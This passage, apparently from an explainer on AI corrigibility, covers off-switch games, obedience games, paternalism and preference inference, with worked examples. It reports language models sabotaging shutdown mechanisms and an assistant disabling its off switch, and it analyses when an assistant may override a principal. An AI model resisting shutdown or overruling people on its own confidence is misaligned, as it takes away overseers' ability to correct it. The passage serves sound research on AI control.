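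$$0.7\times 10\,(1-e)\;-\;0.3\times 20\,e\;=\;7-13e$$

which is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or 46%. A second assistant has seen the principal's calendar and is 98% sure that the dates are firm. For this assistant booking is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so waiting wins only if *e* is below 4%.

| | Assistant 70% sure the act is good | Assistant 98% sure the act is good |
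|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 1 | 9.4 |
| Wait for someone who never errs | 7 | 9.8 |
| Wait for someone who errs 5% of the time | 6.35 | 9.29 |
| Wait for someone who errs 20% of the time | 4.4 | 7.76 |
| Waiting wins if errors are rarer than | 46% | 4% |

The unsure assistant defers to a principal who errs 5% of the time, while the confident one overrules the same principal. How reliable a person must be to deserve a veto therefore depends on how sure the assistant is. The unsure assistant should defer if the person's error rate is below a threshold of 6/13, which is the expected harm divided by the sum of the expected harm and the expected good. When the expected harm is greater than the expected good, the best alternative to deferring is to drop the plan, and the threshold becomes the expected good divided by the same sum. The threshold is always the smaller of these two shares, so it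 can't exceed one half, and it is never worth deferring to someone who is wrong more often than right.

The confident assistant gains 0.11 by overriding the principal if 98% is the right figure. If the right figure is 70%, overriding brings 1 and waiting would have brought 6.35, so the assistant loses nearly fifty times the possible gain. Such faults in the assistant's own beliefs are a different problem from the principal's errors.

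### The formula for a normally distributed belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general expression for Δ by assuming that the assistant's belief about *U* is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean μ is the assistant's best guess, and its variance σ² measures how unsure the assistant is. The principal is noisily rational. For a choice between *U* and 0, the noisy-rationality formula becomes

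$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta U}}$$

The original paper defines β the other way round, so that a large value there means an unreliable person.

The derivation needs one fact about normal distributions, which follows from integration by parts. For any smooth function *f* that does not grow too fast, with slope *f′*,

$$\mathbb{E}[U f(U)]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(U)]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(U)]$$

Putting π in place of *f* gives the value of waiting, μ𝔼[π] + σ²𝔼[π′]. What remains is to subtract the better alternative.

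If μ is positive, that alternative is to act, which is worth μ. The difference is σ²𝔼[π′] − μ(1 − 𝔼[π]), and 1 − 𝔼[π] is the chance that the principal stops the act. If μ is negative, the alternative is to drop the plan, which is worth 0. The difference is then σ²𝔼[π′] − |μ|𝔼[π], and 𝔼[π] is the chance that the principal allows something the assistant would have dropped. In both cases the probability is that of a *correction*, *C*, in which the principal decides against the assistant's best guess. So one formula covers both:

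$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The term |μ|Pr(*C*) is the expected loss from corrections if they came at random. For example, an assistant that expects the act to be worth 10 and expects to be interrupted a third of the time would expect to lose about 3.3.

The opposing term is σ²𝔼[π′], the variance times the average responsiveness of the principal's choice to the stakes. The slope π′ measures how much more likely the principal is to allow an act if it is worth slightly more. For a noisily rational principal, the slope is βπ(1 − π). It is small when β is low, because the principal's answers then hardly depend on what the act is worth. It is also small when π is close to 0 or 1 over the whole range of values the assistant considers possible, because the assistant then knows the answer before it asks. The variance accounts for how much the assistant has to learn.

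The product σ²𝔼[π′] is the covariance between the act's value and the principal's permission, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. For a belief of any other shape, the covariance replaces this product in the formula. In the flight example, with a principal who never errs, the covariance is 6.3 and the random-interruption cost is 0.3. The difference, 6, is how much more waiting is worth than booking at once, which is worth 1.

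The following example shows how the terms change as the assistant becomes less sure. Let μ be 1, and suppose the principal wrongly stops an act worth 1, or wrongly allows one worth −1, 31% of the time. The principal makes fewer errors as the stakes rise. The calculation uses a bell curve for these errors because it gives nearly the same choices as the noisy-rationality formula and is easier to work with.

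| Assistant's uncertainty, σ | σ²𝔼[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(*C*) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | +0.17 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.39 | +0.57 |

The chance of a correction barely changes, but the value of the principal's answer grows more than twentyfold. When μ is exactly 0, corrections cause no loss, and waiting is worthwhile if the person is at all more likely to permit the act when its value is higher.

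### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the other extreme with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, so σ is small. The toddler might press the button because it is red, whether or not anything is wrong with the driving, so 𝔼[π′] is close to zero. That leaves the value lost when the child stops the car. If the trip is worth 10 and the child presses the button half the time, Δ is −5.

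The example concerns the ability to judge, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Making the car less certain wouldn't help much either, since the toddler's commands would still give it no information. If the car estimated that the trip would do more harm than good, it would stop without being told. And if a person tended to stop good acts and allow bad ones, the responsiveness would be negative, and no amount of uncertainty would make it worthwhile to wait for that person's decision.

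Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how unsure an assistant should be about what an adult principal wants, using a version of the game in which the assistant first gets a noisy report of a customer's preferences. The assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the report justified. Adding uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

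Their game also has only one round, and the principal's answer is the assistant's only source of information. If it had another source, an assistant might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

### Other beliefs and other patterns of error

The belief in the flight example has two spikes, at +10 and −20, so it is far from a normal distribution. Wängberg and colleagues object that it is often unnatural to assume normally distributed beliefs and noisily rational people. They also point out that game theory assumes every player is rational, which an erring person is not. They therefore replace that person with a rational one whose reward function is, with some probability, the true one and otherwise its exact opposite. The assistant then faces one of four games, depending on whether the act is good or bad and whether the person wants what is good for them.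 In two of these games the players share an aim, and in the other two one player's gain is the other's loss.

The assistant's best move turns out to depend on only five numbers: the probability *p* that the act is good, the average gain *G* if it is, the average loss *L* if it isn't, the chance *a* that the person stops a good act, and the chance *b* that they allow a bad one. Waiting beats acting when

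$$(1-p)(1-b)\,L\;>\;p\,a\,G$$

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the good they wrongly block.

In the flight example the condition becomes 6(1 − *b*) > 7*a*. Suppose a principal allows 70% of bad bookings (*b* = 0.7) and stops 2% of good ones (*a* = 0.02). The left side is 1.8 and the right side 0.14, so the unsure assistant should still wait for this person. If the principal approves everything without reading it, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and waiting is worth exactly as much as acting. Only wrongful refusals can make waiting worse than acting. If a nervous principal refuses 90% of good bookings, the assistant should act without waiting even if that person catches every bad one, because the left side is 6 and the right side 6.3. All this assumes that asking has no downside of its own, such as delay.

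Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimises their own reward. This objection matters little when the only choice is between allowing and stopping, because the wrong button is then also the worst one. Modelling the person as minimising reward or as simply making a mistake predicts the same wrong choice. The predictions would differ with three or more options, because a person who misses the best option seldom picks the worst. The paper's stronger objection is that the assistant in this version starts with a belief about *U* and never learns anything about what the principal likes.

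### Learning what the principal likes before deciding

Benavoli and colleagues therefore recast the problem as a *signalling game*, in which one player knows something and sends a message, and the other acts on it. The message is a set of choices the principal has made. In their example, a cook compares pairs of risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter, and sometimes gets close comparisons wrong. The assistant uses these comparisons to estimate how much the cook likes each amount and how far off its estimates might be. It then has a new recipe, and can use it, keep the old one, or ask the cook.

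The results match those of the original game:

| | Principal never errs | Principal sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is certain | Waiting ties with the best alternative | Waiting loses |
| Assistant is uncertain | Waiting is never worse | It depends on the numbers |

Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 principals who each gave 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the reward function never deferred. Three methods that also tracked uncertainty led to similar decisions, even though two of them used rough approximations. The simulated principals erred in the way the assistant assumed, so the experiment tests the effect of representing uncertainty but gives little evidence about real cooks. The result still matters in practice because an ordinary neural network trained to predict what people like gives only a single estimate.

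If asking carries any penalty, an assistant that is certain of its choice never defers, even to a principal who never errs. In the flight example, a penalty of 0.5 for interrupting would stop the assistant that is 98% sure from consulting a perfect principal, since 9.8 − 0.5 is less than 9.4. The assistant that is 70% sure would accept a penalty of up to 6. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalise the assistant for asking, but people can't simply decide not to mind interruptions.

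### Options the principal cannot compare

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who judge their options by more than one standard, such as someone choosing between a free but poor life and a secure but unfree one. It proves that such a person, even if fully rational, looks error-prone to an assistant that makes them choose.

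Suppose someone judges trips by comfort and speed. The train scores 8 for comfort and 2 for speed, and the flight scores 3 and 6, so neither is better on both. If forced to choose, the person weighs the two standards as best they can, but the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. When comfort's weight averages 0.5 and typically varies by 0.1, they pick the train 71% of the time. An assistant that fits a single reward function to these choices will conclude that the person prefers the train and mistakenly picks the flight 29% of the time. The apparent error rate is highest where the two standards conflict most, which may be where the person most wants a say.

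The earlier result shows that an assistant with no uncertainty never defers to someone who seems to err. Benavoli and colleagues attribute this to the usual way of collecting data for training language models, in which people must pick the better of two answers and can't say that neither is better. They propose allowing that reply and having the assistant learn a separate reward function for each standard that people use to judge answers. If the principal is rational, waiting is then never *dominated*, meaning that no other option beats it on the standards taken together.

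The theorem doesn't show that the assistant should wait when the proposal and the status quo are incomparable, because acting without asking isn't dominated either. Benavoli and colleagues say that in such cases the assistant remains undecided and takes no action. That may be fine for a recipe, but an assistant helping a traveller whose train leaves in ten minutes needs some further rule.

### When the principal lacks information

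In all these versions the principal knows what the act is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, dropped that assumption and kept the principal perfectly rational. In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains code that works with only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

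| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person on 1.0 faces an average of −1 and refuses, while a person on 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees, so the overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The best policy for the assistant therefore sometimes involves acting without asking, even though the person makes no mistakes.

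Here the person lacks a fact, whereas the toddler lacks judgement. If the assistant could write "this code is for version 2.0" beside the button, the person could decide every case correctly, and the average would be 2, but no label would help the toddler. An assistant that counts every regrettable answer as an error would confuse the two problems. It would judge the person's future, informed decisions by their earlier, uninformed ones, and might take away their veto when it should have explained the missing fact in a sentence.

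Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if its own observations add nothing to what the person knows, and never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to what it knows. Between these extremes, better information for the person can mean less deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always let the person decide if they see only the first digit. If they see the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking and asks about the other. The person can then infer the type of code from being asked, and knows enough to use that information. Garber and colleagues also stress in the published version, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), that letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can reduce deference.

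Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing a person can matter even if it gives them a higher payoff, because the payoff function may leave out things the person cares about, perhaps including being asked. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differing beliefs about the world undermine both the original guarantees and their own, and they leave fixing this to future work.

The assistant can also know something the person doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will fall. The operator on the floor can't see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. To her, the grasp is worth +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the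 robot go ahead. She would step in only if she put the chance above 34%. Asking her carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her mind, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls.

The loss disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then takes the question as a warning and stops the grasp. An assistant that asks about everything would lose this benefit, because its questions would no longer signal a hazard. The example depends on Tong's robot having only two options, carrying out its proposal or asking. In the off-switch game, the robot has a third option, which is to drop the plan.

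### Putting the veto above the task

All these results derive deference from the assistant's uncertainty, so an assistant that becomes sure enough will stop deferring to a fallible person. In their longer paper, Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a *lexicographic* reward, which ranks deference above the task from the start. The assistant first compares options by whether they comply with an instruction to shut down, and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of finished work can make up for ignoring the instruction. The proposal responds to experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

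In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks five goals for an assistant, from highest to lowest priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. He proved that an assistant with this ranking lets people correct it in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. For an assistant that has learned the goals imperfectly and acts over many rounds, he proved an upper limit on the probability that it violates any of the safety goals.

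If a person's order always outranks the assistant's judgment, a confident assistant can't override a careless traveller, but a self-driving car must also obey a toddler who presses its shutdown button. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person of limited rationality understands a shutdown order well enough not to give it by mistake, which is plausible for most adults but false for a small child. They also want conditions that make stopping safe, such as having a qualified pilot ready to take over when an aircraft's autopilot is switched off. If the car responded to the button by pulling over and phoning a parent, the child would only be late for preschool.

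## Following an order or the preference behind it

In the off-switch game, the assistant proposes an action and the principal can veto it. More often, the principal gives an order first, and the assistant has to decide whether to follow it or do something else it thinks the principal would prefer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this decision in a game with many rounds, so the assistant can learn what the principal wants from the orders.

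### A game of repeated orders

In each round, the principal looks at a set of options and orders the assistant to carry out one of them. The assistant sees the options and the order, then carries out whichever option it chooses, and both receive the same reward. Every option has a score on several *features*, which for a hotel might be price and distance from the station. The principal's reward for an option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The principal knows the list of weights, θ, but the assistant doesn't. One round has no effect on the next, so the assistant never gains by trying a strange hotel just to learn. The principal is noisily rational, orders what seems best that day, and doesn't choose orders to teach the assistant.

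Milli and colleagues measured two things in each round *n*, where *o* is the order and *a* is what the assistant does:

$$\mathcal{O}_n=\Pr(a_n=o_n)\qquad\qquad A_n=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a_n)-R(o_n)\big]$$

*Obedience*, 𝒪, is the probability that the assistant does what the principal ordered. The *autonomy advantage*, *A*, is the average extra reward from letting the assistant choose instead of having it follow the order. An assistant that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it must sometimes disobey to do better than the principal's own decisions.

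The best assistant in this game averages all the weights the principal might have, in proportion to their probability, and picks the option that scores highest under that average. Milli and colleagues proved that its autonomy advantage is never negative. Following the order is always one of its options, so it departs from the order only when it expects something better. But the proof assumes that the assistant's model of the principal is correct, since otherwise its expectations could be wrong.

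They also proved that this assistant obeys blindly only if the principal is perfectly rational. If the principal never errs, the order is the best option under every set of weights that could have produced the orders so far, so it is also the best option under their average. If the principal sometimes errs, the assistant eventually learns θ and then follows an order only when it is the best option.

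Suppose a traveller chooses every week between a quiet hotel and a central one. Their preferred hotel is worth 1 more to them than the other, and the assistant doesn't know at first which one they prefer. The table compares an unreliable traveller with a more reliable one.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hotel they like better | 62% of the time | 88% of the time |
| Average weekly loss if the assistant always obeys | 0.38 | 0.12 |
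| Orders before the assistant is 99% sure | about 40 | about 4 |

The unreliable traveller has three times as much to gain as the reliable one from an assistant that overrules them, but the assistant takes ten times as long to learn what they want because their orders are such weak evidence of it. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the autonomy advantage rose more slowly for less rational people but ended higher.

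In this example the best assistant books the hotel that the traveller has ordered more often. This works if the wrong orders are random slips, but if the traveller usually misreads the noise ratings, the assistant would learn to book the wrong hotel.

### Giving the first order the benefit of the doubt

Averaging over all possible weights is slow when there are many features. A faster method is the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the single set of weights that makes the principal's orders most probable. It doesn't use the assistant's prior beliefs.

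In the tea example, the assistant's choice of drink depended on how reliable it assumed the principal to be. In both cases, a maximum-likelihood assistant brings the coffee the principal ordered, because someone who prefers coffee is more likely to order it than someone who prefers tea.

Milli and colleagues proved in general that if any assistant acting on an estimate of the weights θ would follow a noisily rational principal's first order, the maximum-likelihood assistant follows it too. Suppose some weights make the ordered option the best one. Multiplying them by a large enough number raises the stakes until a noisily rational person would almost certainly order that option. The maximum-likelihood estimate fits the order at least as well, so under it the order has a probability above one half, which only the best option can have. The proof needs an upper limit on the size of the weights,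 since otherwise larger ones would always fit better and no estimate would be the best. The Bayes-optimal assistant, which averages over all possible weights, may reject a first order because of its prior belief.

The maximum-likelihood assistant also acts the same way if it has the wrong β, because β and the weights appear only as a product in the noisy-rationality formula. An assistant that assumes β = 2 when the truth is 0.5 will estimate weights a quarter of the right size, but it will still rank the options the same way. The Bayes-optimal assistant uses β to weigh an order against its prior belief, so a wrong value can change what it does.

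This robustness is a disadvantage when an accurate prior belief is a better guide than the principal's word, as it was for the less reliable tea drinker. Milli and colleagues still find the approximation attractive, because an assistant that has just met its principal should err on the side of obedience.

### When the assistant's model leaves something out

The main simulations used ten options, ten features and β = 0.5. (The paper writes this as 2 because its β is the inverse of the one used here.) The program drew the principal's weights and the options' scores at random. By a rough calculation, such a principal orders the best of the ten options about half the time. The maximum-likelihood assistant soon earned more than a blindly obedient one and approached the highest possible advantage. It became less obedient until it followed only the orders that were right, overruling about half of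 all orders.

Disobeying this often is risky if the assistant's model is wrong, so Milli and colleagues tested models with too few features and with too many. With features missing, the assistant disobeyed more than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the principal would have been better off with an assistant that always obeyed. With irrelevant features added, it obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

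For example, a traveller with a bad knee orders a hotel that costs €100 and is 500 metres from the station, because only that one has a lift. The alternatives are an €80 hotel 200 metres away and a €120 hotel 800 metres away. The assistant's model of the traveller's preferences includes price and distance but not lifts. Someone who likes cheap and near hotels would pick the €80 one, and someone with the opposite tastes would pick the €120 one. No weights on those two features make the middle hotel the best, so the assistant treats the order as a slip and books a hotel with stairs. It will do this however often the traveller repeats the order. If the model had a feature for lifts, one order would be enough to suggest that the traveller cares about them. An irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the façade, would also have given the assistant a reason to obey, though a mistaken one.

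Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. For the first ten rounds, the assistant follows every order and checks whether a maximum-likelihood assistant that had seen only that order would have followed it. With the right features, such an assistant nearly always would. If the share of orders it would have followed falls noticeably below 100%, the assistant being tested concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimates. In the simulations, this assistant did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

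The test detects a missing feature only if some orders become impossible to explain without it. When ten randomly drawn options are scored on nine features, each can be the best under some set of weights, so an assistant that lacked one of the principal's ten features would pass. The simulated principals were also noisily rational, as the assistant assumed, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not. They conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should for now make them lean towards obedience and give them more features rather than fewer.

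### Five readings of one order

Milli and colleagues assume that the preference behind an order is a single thing, θ, which the principal knows. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things an assistant might try to serve, which can require different responses to the same order.

Suppose a traveller who has to be at a wedding in Rome on Saturday says, "Book me the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday." The cheapest one leaves at five past midnight and has a twenty-hour stopover. On earlier trips the traveller asked for the cheapest flight, but then paid extra to change to a direct one. Air traffic controllers have just called a strike for Friday, which the traveller hasn't heard about. A doctor has advised the traveller not to fly because of an ear infection, but the traveller would rather bear the pain than spend a night on a train.

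| The assistant serves | Which means doing | So it books |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person told it to do | The flight with the twenty-hour stopover |
| Expressed intentions | What the person meant | A cheap Friday flight at a reasonable hour |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | The direct flight on Friday |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | The direct flight on Thursday evening |
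| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | The night train |

According to Gabriel, researchers largely agree that nobody wants an assistant that takes instructions extremely literally. Working out what the person meant is much better, but an intention can rest on a mistake, as the traveller's does here because of the strike. Their past behaviour doesn't help either, because they have never had to book around a strike. Gabriel makes the same point about emergencies, which are too rare to show up in most people's choices but may matter a great deal.

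Behaviour can also mislead because people adapt to what they can get. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, argues that someone who has had few opportunities may come to want little. A person who took the worst flights for years because they could afford nothing else would look from their bookings as if they didn't mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because people click on things that do them no good.

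Informed preferences are free of errors caused by missing facts and bad reasoning, but nobody can observe them. The assistant has to infer them by correcting the preferences it does observe, according to its own idea of good reasoning. A fully informed person can also have self-destructive aims, like the traveller with the ear infection who has all the medical facts and still wants to fly.

An assistant that served the traveller's interests would book the train. Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely on the core of human well-being, which includes health, security, relationships and autonomy. Because autonomy is included, the train is not obviously better for the traveller even by this standard. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open who should define flourishing and when an assistant may act against a person's stated wishes to promote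 it.

Gabriel proposes that AI should follow moral principles that combine the person's direction with limits on it. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Under this principle the traveller may fly with an ear infection, but probably not with measles.

The assistant in the game of repeated orders comes closest to following informed preferences. The principal already has the facts and makes only random errors, and the assistant tries to do what they would have ordered without those errors. It never changes how much weight the principal gives each consideration, even to improve on it, so it would book the night train only if it had misjudged how much the traveller dislikes that train.

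### Overruling people for their own good

An assistant that books the Thursday flight without asking might be right about the strike and still have done something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines the term as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes this will improve their welfare or promote their interests, values or good. Because the definition includes promoting someone's values, an assistant can be paternalistic even when it understands those values perfectly.

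Consent makes a large difference to whether an assistant should follow an order or the preference behind it. Milli and colleagues mention "Do What I Mean", software from around 1970 that corrected programmers' errors automatically. Programmers who install such a tool have agreed to the corrections. Similarly, a traveller who has told the assistant to move any booking threatened by a strike has agreed to the change, and would have reason to complain if it left the Friday flight in place.

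Philosophers disagree about what may justify interference without consent. Weak paternalists accept it when someone has chosen a means that will defeat their own end, as the Friday flight would by making the traveller miss the wedding. Strong paternalists would also interfere with ends they consider mistaken or irrational, and someone would need to hold this view to justify putting the traveller on the night train. An assistant that infers the principal's weights and acts on them is at most a weak paternalist if its inference is right. If the inference is wrong, the assistant pursues an end the principal doesn't have, as happened to the traveller with the bad knee, even though nobody designed it to be a strong paternalist.

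One argument against interference, given in the encyclopedia, concerns error rather than rights. If nobody can tell when interference helps and when it harms, a rule against it is better than judging case by case. The ten-order test is an attempt to tell these cases apart by calculation. Whether it is good enough depends on how often an assistant with a bad model passes it, and simulations with random weights can't settle that for real principals.

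The game also leaves out that people may mind being overruled. In it, the hotel is worth the same to the traveller whether they chose it or the assistant chose it against their order. If being overruled takes away 0.4, correcting a mistaken order gains only 0.6 instead of 1. If it takes away more than 1, the assistant should follow even orders it knows to be wrong. So part of the objection to paternalism is that the assistant's model lacks a feature for this dislike, which a designer could add.

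Some philosophers would reject that repair because they don't think a person's right to decide is one more quantity to weigh. On Kantian views, denying an adult even a mistaken decision treats them merely as a means to their own good. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises a recent paper by Jonathan Parry, who argues that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they have a right to control how others use their bodies or property. If Parry is right, an assistant needs permission to benefit someone, however large the expected benefit.

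Mill's example of a damaged bridge suggests a compromise. Someone is about to cross the bridge, and a bystander can't warn them because they don't share a language. The bystander may hold them back to find out whether they know about the damage, but if they know and still want to cross, a *soft paternalist* lets them go. An assistant usually doesn't need to hold anyone back, since it can tell the traveller about the strike and then book whatever they choose. By this standard, a writing tool may point out an error in a legal document, but it oversteps if it corrects the error after the user has dismissed the suggestion. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses such a correction as an example of an AI system overriding its user.

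The published rules of two large AI companies generally ask models to follow instructions even when the model or other people might disagree with them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks its model to voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed, but then to try to fix it their way. It also asks the model to consider the user's long-term well-being without being paternalistic. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says its models should follow a ranked set of instructions, in letter and spirit, even when some people might disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that training them to obey only instructions that seem good for society would make the company the judge of morality on a very broad scale. Both companies keep some rules that no user can override, mostly to prevent serious harm. Both also say that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

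Sometimes an assistant has to stop a person before it can explain why. The standard example is a guide dog that refuses to step into traffic, which *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models as a game. The handler proposes a move, and the dog either obeys or stays put. The handler can recognise moves that reach the goal, but only the dog can recognise harmful ones. Unlike the assistant that books a different hotel, the dog can't choose a different move itself, so the handler remains free to propose another.

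Even so, the dog's reward matters. In the game it gains a point for refusing a harmful move, loses a point for refusing a harmless one, and gets nothing for reaching the goal. It would therefore do best in what Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, a place from which no safe move leads to the goal and the dog can go on refusing harmful proposals forever. They argue that the handler can prevent this by insisting on moves that lead to the goal, because the dog loses a point whenever it refuses one. The result assumes that the dog always recognises danger and that its surroundings never change, but Hornig and Mirsky point out that real AI systems make mistakes and real streets change.

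### Advising instead of acting

When there is time to talk, an assistant can suggest an action and leave the principal to carry it out. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant that does this without knowing the person's reward function or biases at the start. At each step it suggests an action, watches what the person does, and updates its beliefs about their reward function and biases. It learns more from some suggestions than others because people with different biases react to them differently, and it takes this into account when it plans.

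The simulated person first picks an act by the noisy-rationality formula, then uses the same formula to choose between that act and the suggestion. They judge each option by how good they think it is, including its later consequences. The second choice has its own rationality parameter, β₂, because comparing two options is easier than finding one among many. With β₂ = 2, the person accepts a suggestion that looks 2 points better 98% of the time and one that looks 2 points worse 2% of the time, so a bad suggestion does little damage. The traveller with the bad knee would turn down the cheaper hotel with stairs, which the assistant that acted by itself had already booked.

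A person judges an assistant's suggestions with the same biases that made help necessary. In an experiment by De Peuter and Kaski, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 sights. About half of them had an *anchoring bias*, meaning that they refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that knows about this bias can suggest nearby sights first and move the route gradually towards better ones. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant worked out which people had the bias, and after 11 interactions it did significantly better than versions that assumed either that everybody had it or that nobody did.

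They also compared advice with automation, in which the assistant learns the person's reward function by watching them or asking questions and then makes the decisions itself. On the day trips, advice beat every automated method from 18 interactions onward. In a second experiment, people managed a stock of three products for 50 rounds while overestimating or underestimating demand:

| Who decides | Average total reward |
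|---|---|
| The person, without help | 123.7 |
| The assistant, after watching the person for ten rounds | 165.6 |
| The person or the assistant, as the assistant judges best | 175.0 |
| The person, with advice | 185.5 |
| An automated system that knows the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice achieved 97% of the improvement that a system with perfect knowledge of the person's aims could offer. De Peuter and Kaski found that the advising assistant had learned only slightly more about the simulated people than the other assistants had, and they attribute most of its success to people ignoring its bad suggestions. But the person had to make all 50 decisions. When people could spend only a little effort, the best method was to automate immediately, using the assistant's initial guess. For intermediate amounts of effort, a hybrid that could both advise and act was best. The hybrid could also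 get around the anchoring bias by changing the trip itself, but then the person could no longer stop a bad change.

These simulated people responded to advice exactly as the assistant's model predicted, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens if that model is wrong. Some evidence about what real people want comes from *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, in which Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Respondents broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own.

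People may be worse at rejecting bad advice than the formula implies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, describes a group of users who repeatedly asked for approval of their spending, dating and career choices. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they replied with phrases such as "you're right" and "I'll do it". In the formula, a suggestion from the assistant doesn't change what the person thinks an act is worth. For these users it apparently did, which makes the probability of switching high whether or not the advice is good.

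An accurate model of someone's biases also makes it easier to exploit them. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant could use such a model to weaken the person's control. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) favours AI tools that help consumers overcome their biases while leaving them free to choose, but he sees the same danger in tools that serve a self-interested company and thinks legal safeguards are necessary. For example, an assistant that earns a commission on the central hotel could mention that hotel first to a traveller who tends to take the first suggestion, and the traveller would still make the choice.

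## Why behaviour alone cannot separate errors from preferences

The assistant that planned day trips could find out who had an anchoring bias because De Peuter and Kaski had built a description of that bias into it. Even the simplest methods start from some model of how the principal makes mistakes, such as the noisy-rationality formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an assistant can't learn both the errors and the preferences just by watching the principal, however long it watches.

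### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Suppose a woman eats cake every night, although there is always fruit in the kitchen. She may like cake better and act on it. She may hate cake but plan in a way that always gets her what she wants least. Or she may not care what she eats and take the cake out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann call each of these a *decomposition* of her behaviour. It consists of a planner *p*, the process that turns what she wants into what she does, and a reward function *R*. Together they must produce her policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π.

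| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What she does | How an assistant would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Eats cake | Buy more cake |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Eats cake | Throw the cake away |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Eats cake | Do nothing |

The perverse planner predicts her dinners just as well as the others do, so her dinners are no reason to dismiss it, even though most people would do so at once.

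### Why every reward function fits

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is true because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given. For example, a woman who keeps eating cake might want above all to win a chess tournament, and a planner that always leads to eating cake would still fit everything she does.

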